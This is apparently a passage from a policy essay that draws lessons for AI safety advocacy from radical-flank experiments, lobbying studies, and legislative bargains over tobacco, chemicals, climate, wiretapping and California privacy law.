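Unlike surveys and interviews, experiments can separate the effect of a group's choices from the circumstances that led to them, because researchers randomly assign what each participant encounters. Several experiments have tested whether a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics, makes the movement's moderates look reasonable, which bears on how a movement should divide its labor. A radical flank could also make moderates look worse, since the public might judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

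In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately, which earlier studies had not done.

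In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. In the climate experiment, a group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The radical version of this group damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

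The table gives average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| First group's agenda | First group's tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Participants who read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Political party made no detectable difference, and the tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause. The effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). If answers followed a bell curve, the average participant who read about radical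 tactics would support the moderates more than about 56% of those who did not.

A radical agenda had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, and their average support barely changed. It did reduce support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical.

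The agenda result is the relevant one for AI safety, because groups that demand a ban on superintelligence mostly pursue it by lawful means such as petitions and briefings. On this evidence, their demand alone would not make an audit bill look more moderate to the public. The tactics result does not justify violence, because radical tactics reduced support for the radicals themselves, and the researchers measured attitudes, not arrests, injuries or how a frightened legislature might respond.

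Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favored a positive effect. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which encourages comparison. Outside an experiment, people may hear about a violent protest and only much later about a moderate group. By then, they may remember only that "those activists" threw stones. Opponents would also try to blur the two groups together, which no one did in the experiments.

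Later experiments support the idea less consistently. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave participants a fake newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent, or nonviolent with a violent radical flank. One experiment, with 485 participants, was about a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. The other, with 455, was about an American campaign against fracking. Both measured whether people intended to take part or donate.

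In the catering experiment, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the fracking experiment, it reduced support for the radicals instead, and participants who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. Sample size may partly explain the difference. With about 150 people reading each version of the article, an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. Dasch and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor overturn the earlier result.

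None of these participants had to vote on a law or negotiate one. A radical demand can also help moderates by worsening what their opponents can expect if they refuse a deal. A trade association might accept audits to head off a ban that had a realistic chance of passing, whatever the public thought of the people demanding it, but could ignore a ban that had no chance. An experiment on public attitudes cannot distinguish these two situations.

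### Field experiments on lobbying

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They randomly chose which legislators would receive a lobbyist's research on a bill, then counted how many publicly supported it.

The 2016 experiment in a southern state used the most personal form of contact. A disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in their offices on bills such as a tax cut for disabled veterans. Other legislators got the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff. The researchers counted which legislators cosponsored the bills.

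In the other three experiments, all in a northern state, a college's lobbyist or the president of a colleges' association sent legislators research on education funding. Legislators do not cosponsor individual budget items, so the researchers counted tweets of support.

| Experiment | Legislators | No research from a lobbyist | Research from a lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
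| Education funding, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Education funding, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% |

The lobbyists' research did not increase support in any of the four, and providing it for a second year did not help either. Of the legislators who received research in both 2016 and 2017, 1.2% tweeted support in 2017, compared with 2.4% of those who received none.

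The legislative staffer seemed to do much better, with 26.7% support. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than an advocate. However, the staffer's briefings happened to cover two already popular bills disproportionately often. Adjusting for differences between bills reduced the staffer's advantage over no briefing from about 10 percentage points to 4 (standard error 3.1), which chance could explain. Their conclusion about trust depends heavily on an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings made legislators about 60% more likely to support a bill.

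The null results for lobbyists are also limited. In the veterans' experiment, the adjusted estimate was a fall of 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is compatible with a gain of up to about 3 points, enough to matter in a close vote. Very few legislators tweeted about education funding, and none did in 2018, so the last experiment is weak evidence about outcomes other than tweets. Still, the results make large effects unlikely. Camp and colleagues mention a different experiment, by Grose and others, in which lobbying raised public support by 12 points when the lobbyist took a legislator's staffer to dinner, but had no such effect when they talked in the capitol building.

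A safety group that sends a well-researched page to every member of a legislature late in the session will probably change few positions. Engineers or auditors whom legislators already trust might be more persuasive, but the staffer's results are too uncertain to show this.

The experiments provide much less evidence about bargaining. The lobbyists supplied information and asked for support but offered no concession in return, and they did so after legislators had largely settled what the bills would contain. In the northern state, the researchers also excluded party leaders, because the college's lobbyist needed to contact all of them, and in 2018 they excluded the heads of key committees. A group would negotiate over a clause with these leaders and committee heads.

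Randomising a concession would be difficult because every legislator votes on the same bill, which either gives an agency the power to block models or doesn't. A safety group could still test one part of the bargain. After agreeing to drop that power in return for the trade association's endorsement, it could choose at random which undecided legislators hear of the endorsement first, and record their positions before the others find out. That would measure how much support the endorsement brought.

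## Case histories: tobacco, chemicals and climate

Scholars and former participants have described several whole bargains in detail, from the first offer to the law's enforcement years later, which no experiment can cover. In American campaigns on smoking, toxic chemicals and climate change, some advocates negotiated with the industry they wanted regulated, while others with much the same aims refused or held out for more.

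### Tobacco

American health advocates had made deals with cigarette companies long before 1997, and mostly regretted them. In *Smoke in Their Eyes*, Michael Pertschuk summed up the industry's strategy as "give an inch to gain a decade". Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had worked for tobacco controls for more than 35 years.

In 1965 Congress made tobacco companies print a health warning on cigarette packets. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes that law as a long-term win for the companies. The law stopped states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising for the next 44 years, and the warning gave companies a defence against smokers who sued. In 1970 advocates helped to get cigarette advertising off television and radio. Until then, broadcasters had to carry a free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials.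 Those messages disappeared along with the commercials, and the companies moved their marketing to billboards and elsewhere.

By 1996 both sides had reasons to consider a bigger deal. Pertschuk mainly wanted Congress to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad authority over how companies make, market and advertise cigarettes. But the Republicans who controlled Congress disliked the agency, and smokers had been suing for thirty years without collecting any money, so the advocates' prospects without a deal looked poor.

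The companies' prospects without a deal were also getting worse. In 1994 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, had claimed that existing law let the agency regulate nicotine as a drug. Mississippi had sued the companies that year for the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states were following. Jurors had tended to blame smokers for their own illnesses, but these suits were over losses to taxpayers, who were harder to blame.

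In April 1996 the historian Richard Kluger proposed a trade in *The New York Times Magazine*. Congress would give tobacco companies immunity from lawsuits over the harm their products did, and in return the companies would accept FDA regulation, much larger warnings, limits on smoking at work and a doubled federal cigarette tax. Pertschuk found immunity galling. But since no victim had ever won any money, it seemed that advocates would lose little by granting something the companies would value highly.

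A year later, on 3 April 1997, the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met state attorneys general and trial lawyers in secret at a Virginia hotel. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids was the one health advocate there. In June the negotiators announced a "global settlement" of the litigation, but Congress would have to write it into law. The settlement included FDA regulation and limits on marketing, and in return the companies wanted protection from lawsuits.

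The proposal split the health movement. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review of Pertschuk's book by a reporter who had covered the events, describes two groups of critics. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who had won strong tobacco controls in California, thought the settlement was an industry ploy and preferred to work through states and cities. He told CorpWatch at the time that the industry was "really on the ropes" (*Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*). Kessler and the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop did want Congress to act but kept pressing for tougher measures and higher taxes. Activists picketed Myers's office with flyers accusing him of selling out the public's health.

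In 1998 a Senate committee led by John McCain approved a bill based on the settlement by 19 votes to 1, according to Publishers Weekly. By then the industry had retreated from broad immunity and was asking for a predictable yearly cap on what courts could make it pay and, in some cases, limits on punitive damages. But senators kept raising the bill's cost and cutting the legal protection. Eventually the companies withdrew their support for any legislation, and the bill failed. The bargaining models described earlier predict that an opponent will withdraw once a deal is worth less to it than its fallback.

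The companies then settled directly with the states, without Congress. Viscusi and Hersch put the settlement's value at about $250 billion over its first 25 years. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004) reported that the settlement created a foundation for public education about tobacco but otherwise did not restrict how states used the money. Governors had pledged to spend a significant part of it on health, education and helping people stop smoking, but Washington Monthly complained that states had mostly used it to fill potholes and budget gaps.

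Pertschuk blames the defeat partly on the industry and its friends in Congress, but thinks the movement's own leaders dealt the final blows. Shatenstein, in a review also called *Smoke in their eyes*, objected that Pertschuk had made too little of Myers's decision to attend the Virginia meeting without telling other advocates. Myers's organisation was new, and former allies who felt betrayed were unlikely to follow it. Pertschuk concedes that Myers should have kept them informed. If Shatenstein is right, the way Myers entered the talks did as much damage as anything in the terms, and a mandate agreed beforehand might have prevented some of that damage.

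*The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compared the terms of the rejected 1997 deal with the laws, court judgments and settlements of the next six years. It found that advocates had won many of the same policies anyway, and several that went further. The main exception was FDA regulation, which was the part Pertschuk wanted most. The comparison therefore supports the deal's critics unless FDA authority is given most of the weight, in which case it supports Myers. Glantz had led the opposition to the deal, so he had a stake in the result.

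In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that existing law did not let the FDA regulate tobacco, so advocates needed Congress to pass a new law. Congress did so in June 2009, twelve years after the proposed settlement. Glantz and colleagues describe the law as a compromise between health organisations and Philip Morris that originated in the 1997 talks. It let the FDA set standards for tobacco products and reduce their nicotine. It also put into effect the agency's 1996 limits on marketing to young people and required large picture warnings. But the FDA may not ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero, and it must consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would encourage smuggling. Glantz and colleagues expected those conditions to lead to years of lawsuits.

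The 2009 law also included an exchange over preemption. States regained the power to restrict cigarette advertising, which they had lost in 1965, but could no longer set standards for the product itself, except on fire safety. That exception exists because states had already written their own fire-safety rules while the industry was blocking federal ones. An earlier federal bar on state product standards would have prevented those rules.

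Philip Morris had several reasons to support regulation. It was the market leader, and rules that make a market harder to change tend to favor the leader. In 1996 it had begun Project Sunrise, an eleven-year plan to restore its reputation as a responsible company, and being "FDA regulated" might help. Its position was like that of the bootleggers in Yandle's story. The law also gave tobacco companies and growers three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, though a federal judge had found in 2006 that the companies had broken racketeering law and corrupted science.

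Glantz and colleagues also make a more practical criticism, that advocates kept to an old bargain after their position had improved. The two sides had settled the main terms several years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. By 2009 Democrats controlled the White House and Congress, and in May an appeals court upheld the racketeering judgment. Advocates could have asked for more, but they might then have lost Philip Morris's support and the votes that came with it. Glantz and colleagues offer no vote count to show that a stronger bill would have passed.

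The law banned strawberry, chocolate and other flavors but not menthol, which is in about 70% of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans. The FDA could still ban menthol by regulation. It proposed to do so in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

The advocates therefore eventually achieved their distinctive goal, with limits, despite the failure of 1998 and without granting the immunity that had divided them. This vindicates the critics only if the delay did little harm. Kluger had thought comprehensive regulation could prevent hundreds of thousands of early deaths, or even millions. If even a small part of that estimate was right, the twelve-year delay did serious harm. But a settlement that protected the companies from lawsuits might have discouraged the kind of litigation that exposed their conduct.

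### Chemicals

The 2016 reform of American chemicals law is the closest parallel to the dispute over preempting state AI laws. In both, an industry facing a growing number of state rules offered to accept federal ones if Congress limited what states could do.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was supposed to let the EPA control dangerous chemicals, but by the 2010s hardly anyone thought it worked. Environmental and health groups wanted the EPA to examine chemicals properly and restrict the harmful ones. Chemical companies wanted uniform national rules and more certainty. Without a deal, the weak federal law would remain and states would go on writing their own restrictions. *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that disagreements about preemption, or when federal law should override state law, had already defeated earlier attempts at reform.

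The Environmental Defense Fund, a large non-profit that often works with companies, took part in negotiating the bill. *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal* (Denison, 2016) gives the account of the group's lead specialist, who had worked on the issue for many years. Other groups held out for stronger terms. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2016), a senator thanked the 450 organisations in the Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families coalition for standing firm despite "the pressure to step back". The senator had worked with the coalition and was unlikely to belittle it, so the praise is weak evidence that holding out improved the bill.

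Under the agreed clause, whether federal law preempts a state restriction on a chemical, such as a ban on a solvent used in paint strippers, depends on what the EPA does about that chemical.

- If the EPA has not begun a formal evaluation of the solvent, the state may ban it.
- Once the EPA has given the solvent high priority and published the scope of its evaluation, the state may not adopt a new ban. This pause ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or misses the legal deadline for it, whichever comes first.
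- If the EPA concludes that the solvent poses no unreasonable risk, the state may not restrict the uses that the EPA examined.
- If the EPA finds a risk and issues a rule, that rule displaces state restrictions on the same uses and risks.

The clause takes power from states only over chemicals the EPA has taken up, whereas a general bar on state laws would apply even if the agency did nothing. State restrictions from before 22 April 2016 stay in force, and a state can ask the EPA for a waiver. Otherwise, a state may not go beyond a federal rule on the same use. The danger for advocates is that the EPA may wrongly find that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, which would leave people with neither federal nor state protection.

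The Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Hails Passage of Bi-Partisan Chemical Safety Reform* (2016) reports that the House passed the bill by 403 votes to 12 and calls it the first major environmental law in more than two decades. Before the vote, the Environmental Defense Fund (2016) had acknowledged that it disliked some provisions of the compromise, but judged every major section better than the old law. Senator Patrick Leahy said that the negotiations had taken three difficult years (Congressional Record, *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*, 2016).

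Ten years of enforcement have given both sides of the old argument some evidence. Toxic-Free Future's *House Majority Introduces Chemical Industry-Backed Bill to Weaken Federal Protections* credits the law with federal bans on asbestos and on paint strippers containing methylene chloride, which had killed dozens of people, as well as a phase-out of degreasers containing the cancer-causing solvent TCE. It also says the law has kept some new chemicals off the market. Toxic-Free Future issued the statement jointly with Safer States, which campaigns for state restrictions. Both groups now defend the law, whatever they thought of its preemption clause.

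But the EPA has been slow. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported in June that the agency was falling further behind its legal deadlines. It was under a court order to complete ten risk evaluations by the end of the year, and it still had to propose restrictions on fourteen chemicals. It is supposed to review a new chemical within 90 days but had a backlog of 571 submissions. Companies were challenging the rules on asbestos and methylene chloride in court. In May an appeals court sent a rule on a flame retardant back to the EPA because the agency had not justified leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. At a Senate hearing in March, a former head of the EPA's chemicals office said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*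 (2026).

Delay harms advocates less under this clause than it would under a general bar on state laws, because the pause ends and states can act again when the EPA misses the deadline for an evaluation. Someone negotiating over AI could copy that design, so that a federal agency would have to finish its work on time to keep states from acting.

At the same hearing, a witness for a coalition of chemical companies also complained that unclear wording in the 2016 law had led the EPA to treat most new chemicals as possible risks and restrict them. In the first half of 2026, the agency found only 13 submissions unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. On new chemicals, the advocates may therefore have gained more from the compromise than the companies expected.

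In 2026 the companies got a chance to change the law. The EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical manufacturers, which help fund its work, was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had a reason to reopen the law. A House committee released a draft in January, and the American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' trade association, backed it, as Chemical Processing's *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews* (2026) reported. A Senate draft followed in February. The Alliance for Health and Safe Chemicals warned in *New Proposal in Congress Would Gut Key Provisions* (2026) that the drafts would weaken the EPA's reviews and undermine the states' power to protect their residents. Neither draft had become a formal bill by June.

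Advocates had to return to Congress to keep the money for enforcement. The preemption clause had no expiry date, so the industry already had its limits on state law and could ask for more. This is a mild, real version of the deal described earlier, in which the bar on state laws outlasts the safety duties. If the 2016 negotiators had made the preemption clause and the enforcement money expire together, the industry would have needed the renewal as much as the advocates did.

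### Climate

In the climate campaign, companies and environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to negotiate a compromise and lobby for it together. They announced the partnership in January 2007. It included the heads of more than two dozen large companies, among them Duke Energy, BP and Alcoa, as well as Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental organisations. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their chief executives took part in long negotiations.

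They wanted a national cap-and-trade system. The government would set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and issue allowances that added up to the limit. Companies could trade the allowances, so those able to cut emissions cheaply would do most of the cutting. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund had helped persuade a Republican president to back a similar system for the pollution that causes acid rain, and that system had cut emissions further and more cheaply than expected. Many environmentalists concluded that business support would bring Republican votes.

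Without a deal, there would be no national limit on carbon, though courts had confirmed that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. The companies knew that Democrats might legislate after the 2008 election, and wanted a say in the terms. USCAP's blueprint of January 2009 proposed giving away many emission allowances rather than auctioning them. Dodyk describes the blueprint as a compromise with weak emissions targets and permissive rules on offsets, which are credits that polluters can buy instead of cutting their own emissions. The National Wildlife Federation left the partnership early that year.

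The blueprint became the model for the Waxman-Markey bill, which the House passed by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009. It was the first national climate bill to pass either chamber. It never came to a vote in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no Republican senator would support any version of it.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that the strategy itself was at fault. She describes the bargain inside USCAP as lopsided. A company could help write a favorable bill and still belong to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups could not campaign for tougher terms without the partnership collapsing, so they kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets. They also needed a deal more than the companies did.

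Skocpol also thinks USCAP was bargaining with the wrong people. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republicans had come to fear conservative donors and primary voters, and the approval of some electric companies could not offset that. Few voters knew what the bill was for. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% said they understood the term "cap and trade".

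Skocpol contrasts the climate campaign with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that campaigned for health reform in the same Congress. It had $47 million and a network across dozens of states. It demanded a government-run insurance option, which was more than the Senate would accept, but dropped the demand in the final weeks and stayed in the campaign. Its local members kept pressing wavering Democrats, which nobody did for the climate bill, and the health law passed in March 2010.

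Eric Pooley, an Environmental Defense Fund executive who had written a history of the campaign, replied to Skocpol in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He agreed that environmentalists had no answer to the conservative Tea Party movement, but thought Skocpol was blaming the most effective part of the campaign, USCAP. He argued that USCAP ended business's unofficial veto over climate bills and was the main reason the House passed one. According to Pooley, its founders never meant it to win the Senate alone, but the other alliances they tried to build with unions, veterans and religious groups were weaker. He added that many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them.

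Pooley's claim about the House is believable, since the bill would have failed if four supporters had switched their votes. But Pooley's last point also supports Skocpol, because the concessions that brought in companies may have lost USCAP the support of environmental groups with many members.

In another reply, published by Grist, the climate writer Joe Romm blamed President Obama, who pursued health reform first, for most of the avoidable part of the failure. Romm also thought Democrats should have used budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only 51 votes. According to Pooley's book, which Romm quotes, Reid suggested this in March 2009 to the heads of Duke Energy and Environmental Defense Fund, who talked him out of it. Duke's chief executive regarded the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the bill would meet the company's specifications, a reason for wanting it that Environmental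 Defense Fund did not share.

It may not have mattered, since, as Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Romm is more convincing on the comparison with health reform, which needed only Democratic votes. The health campaign's local network may have helped, but the campaign had an easier task.

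Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, combined lobbying records with estimates of how the defeated Waxman–Markey bill would have changed the value of listed companies, to identify which companies expected to gain and which expected to lose. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill (EPIC, *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*). Those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

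Meng and Rode then used a model of the contest to calculate that lobbying as a whole had cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives the drop as 55% to 42%. They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that the whole policy would have been worth about $460 billion.

If the estimate is right, lobbying did serious damage, but the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing even if no company had lobbied. The result depends on the model and on share prices, and it combines the effects of all lobbying, so it cannot show whether USCAP's bargain helped. A summary by emLab, the research group that Meng worked with, suggests that giving free allowances to carefully chosen companies could make a future bill more likely to pass. Environmentalists disliked this concession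 more than any other, but it may be worth making to companies that would otherwise fight hard. Giving free allowances to companies that already expected to gain from the bill would achieve much less.

The environmental groups did not get their distinctive goal, a national limit on carbon, in any form. Skocpol thinks the attempt also weakened them by provoking opponents who then tried to take away the EPA's existing powers. Bill McKibben, a founder of the climate group 350.org, questioned in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* whether passing the bill would have achieved enough. He argued that half a health reform still helps patients, but a small price on carbon might come too late to matter.

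### Comparing the bargains

Tobacco takes two rows in this table because its first bargain failed and its second passed.

| Bargain | Industry's position without a deal | Main concession by advocates | Distinctive goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1997–98 | Growing state lawsuits, which it could settle without Congress | Limits on lawsuits | Not achieved |
| Tobacco, 2009 | Damaged reputation and a Democratic government | No cigarette ban, no zero-nicotine rule, no state product standards | Achieved with limits: FDA authority |
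| Chemicals, 2016 | Differing state rules | Preemption, chemical by chemical | Achieved, but slow in practice: stronger EPA powers |
| Climate, 2009–10 | No national carbon limit, but possible EPA rules | Free allowances, offsets and weak targets | Not achieved |

Both bargains that became law had the support of a powerful opponent that wanted something only Congress could provide. Chemical companies wanted uniform national rules, and Philip Morris wanted federal regulation. In 1998, by contrast, the cigarette companies found that they could settle the states' lawsuits without an act of Congress. Many energy companies would have been content with no climate law. Before conceding anything, advocates might therefore ask whether their opponent needs a law or would merely tolerate one.

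Party control explains less than one might expect. A Republican Congress and a Democratic president agreed on the chemicals law, while the climate bill failed when Democrats held the White House and both chambers. Unity among advocates did not decide the results either. Advocates were divided over all four bargains, and the chemicals bill passed by an enormous margin even though a coalition of 450 groups had held out for more. That weakens Pertschuk's case that division killed the 1998 tobacco bill, although the tobacco dissenters also helped raise the price to the companies until they withdrew.

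Four bargains cannot establish any of this firmly. These four are well known because they were large, dramatic and bitterly disputed, and people wrote books about them. A quiet deal that added one useful clause to a spending bill, or an offer that a group turned down in private, would leave no such record. The famous cases could therefore make bargaining look worse than it is, if quiet deals usually succeed, or better than it is, if groups routinely give up their main demands without anyone noticing.

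Much of the testimony comes from people defending their own decisions. Pertschuk's book is openly a defence of Myers, Glantz co-wrote the studies that supported his position, and Pooley worked for an organisation at the centre of the climate campaign. The cases are also not independent, because the Environmental Defense Fund negotiated in two of them and may have carried the same habits and contacts from one to the other.

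Hindsight affects the verdicts too. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* points out that if the recession had come later, or the Senate had not needed 60 votes, the climate bill would have passed and people would now praise USCAP's strategy. The verdict also depends on when it is made. A historian writing in 1999 would have called the rejection of the tobacco settlement a disaster, but one writing in 2004 could say that advocates had won most of its terms anyway, and by 2009 they had also won FDA authority over tobacco.

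Time is also the largest difference between tobacco and AI. The surgeon general's report on smoking came out in 1964, and the FDA gained authority over tobacco 45 years later. Cigarettes changed fairly little in between, so advocates who rejected a poor deal could count on the same companies selling much the same product when the next chance came. AI safety groups cannot assume that the systems they want to regulate will resemble today's even five years from now.

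## Case histories: wiretapping, privacy and Europe's AI code

Computer networks change much faster than cigarettes, so bargains over them better show what happens to a deal when the technology changes. In one of the earliest, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990 to defend civil liberties online, helped write an American wiretapping law, though it would have preferred no law.

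### The wiretap law of 1994

From 1992 the FBI wanted Congress to make phone companies design their digital networks so that police could tap them. EFF opposed the idea, and *Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel, 1994) gave EFF much of the credit for defeating the version drafted under President George H. W. Bush. In 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had helped to stop earlier proposals, concluded that some version was bound to pass. They set out to write a narrower bill and asked EFF to help. That bill became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

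When the two sponsors introduced the bill, EFF (1994) listed the protections in it:

- Police would need a court order, based on "specific and articulable facts", to see whom someone had emailed or which online groups they had joined. Until then a subpoena, which needs no judge, had been enough.
- Phone companies could not reveal a caller's location to police who had permission only to record dialled numbers.
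- A phone company's employee had to start each tap, so police could not do it remotely.
- Companies did not have to decode encrypted messages unless they held the key.
- Anyone could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change a wiretapping method that endangered the network's security.
- The law covered phone companies but not internet providers, email or other online services.

EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, still did not think the law was necessary. The bill kept its main purpose of making phone networks easy to tap.

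The Electronic Privacy Information Center, another Washington group, wanted no bill at all. Its letter to the House Judiciary Committee, reprinted by Computer underground Digest (1994), argued that the FBI had not shown that new technology was obstructing its wiretaps. It also warned that the bill would deliberately build weaknesses into the phone network that criminals and foreign spies could use, and that Congress could later apply the same principle to encryption. The American Civil Liberties Union and several smaller groups also asked Congress to drop the bill.

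The two camps disagreed mainly about what would happen without a deal. In Weinstein, Denning and Rotenberg (1994), *Special Issue on the Digital Telephony Bill*, Marc Rotenberg, the center's director, argued that waiting until the next year would give privacy groups time to press for something better. The FBI was relying on a survey of 183 obstructed investigations that it had refused to release, and a judge had just given it 30 days to hand it over. In a memo that EFF (1994) circulated in its newsletter, Edwards replied that phone companies were already designing wiretap access with the FBI in closed meetings. Without a law, those meetings would continue and nobody outside could challenge the results. EFF also expected to have fewer allies in the next Congress.

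That November the Republicans won both chambers, so EFF was right that many of its allies would lose power. But the new Congress did not always side with the FBI. EFF (1996) later took credit for helping to defeat funding for the law in 1994 and 1995, and Congress approved the money only in 1996, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). Both chambers had passed CALEA by voice vote, which suggests that its opponents were far from stopping it. But EFF had already endorsed the bill by then, so the votes don't show what would have happened if EFF had fought it.

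### The split in EFF

Many of EFF's members felt betrayed, and some suspected that its donors had influenced the bargain. Telecommunications companies had given EFF $155,000 in 1993, about 15% of its contributions. The final bill authorised $500 million of public money to pay phone companies for the changes. Rotenberg told Garfinkel that EFF's objections went away once the phone companies' did. EFF said it wanted the government to pay because a fixed budget would limit how much surveillance equipment the FBI could demand. Government payment suited both privacy and the phone companies, so the request isn't evidence of which one EFF had in mind.

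In October 1994, soon after the bill passed, EFF's board decided to stop bargaining in Washington. Meeks (1994), in *Changes in the Wind At EFF*, reported that the board fired Berman that month, chiefly over the group's management and finances, though it also disliked how far he had moved EFF from its grassroots origins. Berman called the report that he was fired "baloney". According to Meeks, the board thought Berman had done an excellent job improving the bill, so a group can negotiate good terms and still lose its supporters' trust.

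EFF's policy staff left with Berman to found the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), with seed money from AT&T, Microsoft, Apple and two regional phone companies. CDT kept up the contacts with Congress and industry, and eWeek's later profile *Bridge to the Hill* described it as a bridge between often opposed camps. EFF went back to campaigning. The movement ended up with a bargaining organisation and a campaigning one, the kind of division that Leicht recommends for AI safety, but the split came about through a public quarrel. CDT's funding made co-optation an obvious worry, but CDT still went to court beside EFF when the government later extended the law.

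### How the internet exemption failed

The exemption for the internet lasted eleven years. CALEA exempted companies insofar as they provided information services, and the congressional report on the bill named internet providers as an example. But the law also let the FCC treat other companies as phone companies if their services replaced a substantial part of local telephone service and covering them was in the public interest. In 2004 the Justice Department asked the FCC to use this power on broadband and internet calls, and the FCC agreed in 2005.

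The D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) sets out the FCC's reasoning that broadband had replaced the phone line people once used to dial an internet provider, and that internet calls had replaced ordinary ones. The FCC therefore classed both as hybrids and applied the law to the parts that worked as a phone network. Two of the three judges found this a reasonable reading of a clause in which Congress had left the decision to the agency. The third wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute", as CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reported. Leahy, who had sponsored the law, also thought the ruling went against what Congress had intended. The Center for Democracy and Technology and EFF jointly asked for a rehearing in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2006).

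The groups that wanted no bill had therefore been partly right about the precedent. According to EFF's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994*, the FBI sought powers over all online communications in 2010 and again in 2013, without success at the time. But the FBI's original proposals would have covered every communications network from the beginning, and federal law still requires a court order to see online records. Whether EFF bargained well depends on whether one compares CALEA with no law or with the FBI's bill.

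An AI law could have the same weakness. Suppose Congress required audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and let an agency adjust the threshold as technology changed. Safety groups would want that flexibility, because a fixed threshold might soon miss dangerous models. But a less sympathetic agency could raise the threshold until the audits covered almost nobody. A safer clause would let the agency extend the audit requirement but require a vote of Congress to narrow it.

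### California's privacy measure

EFF could offer the bill's sponsors advice and an endorsement, but it could not threaten them with anything worse than the FBI's bill. In California, Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had a threat to use before he began negotiating. Californians can put a law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures, and Mactaggart spent nearly $3.5 million to do this for a consumer privacy measure, according to CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018).

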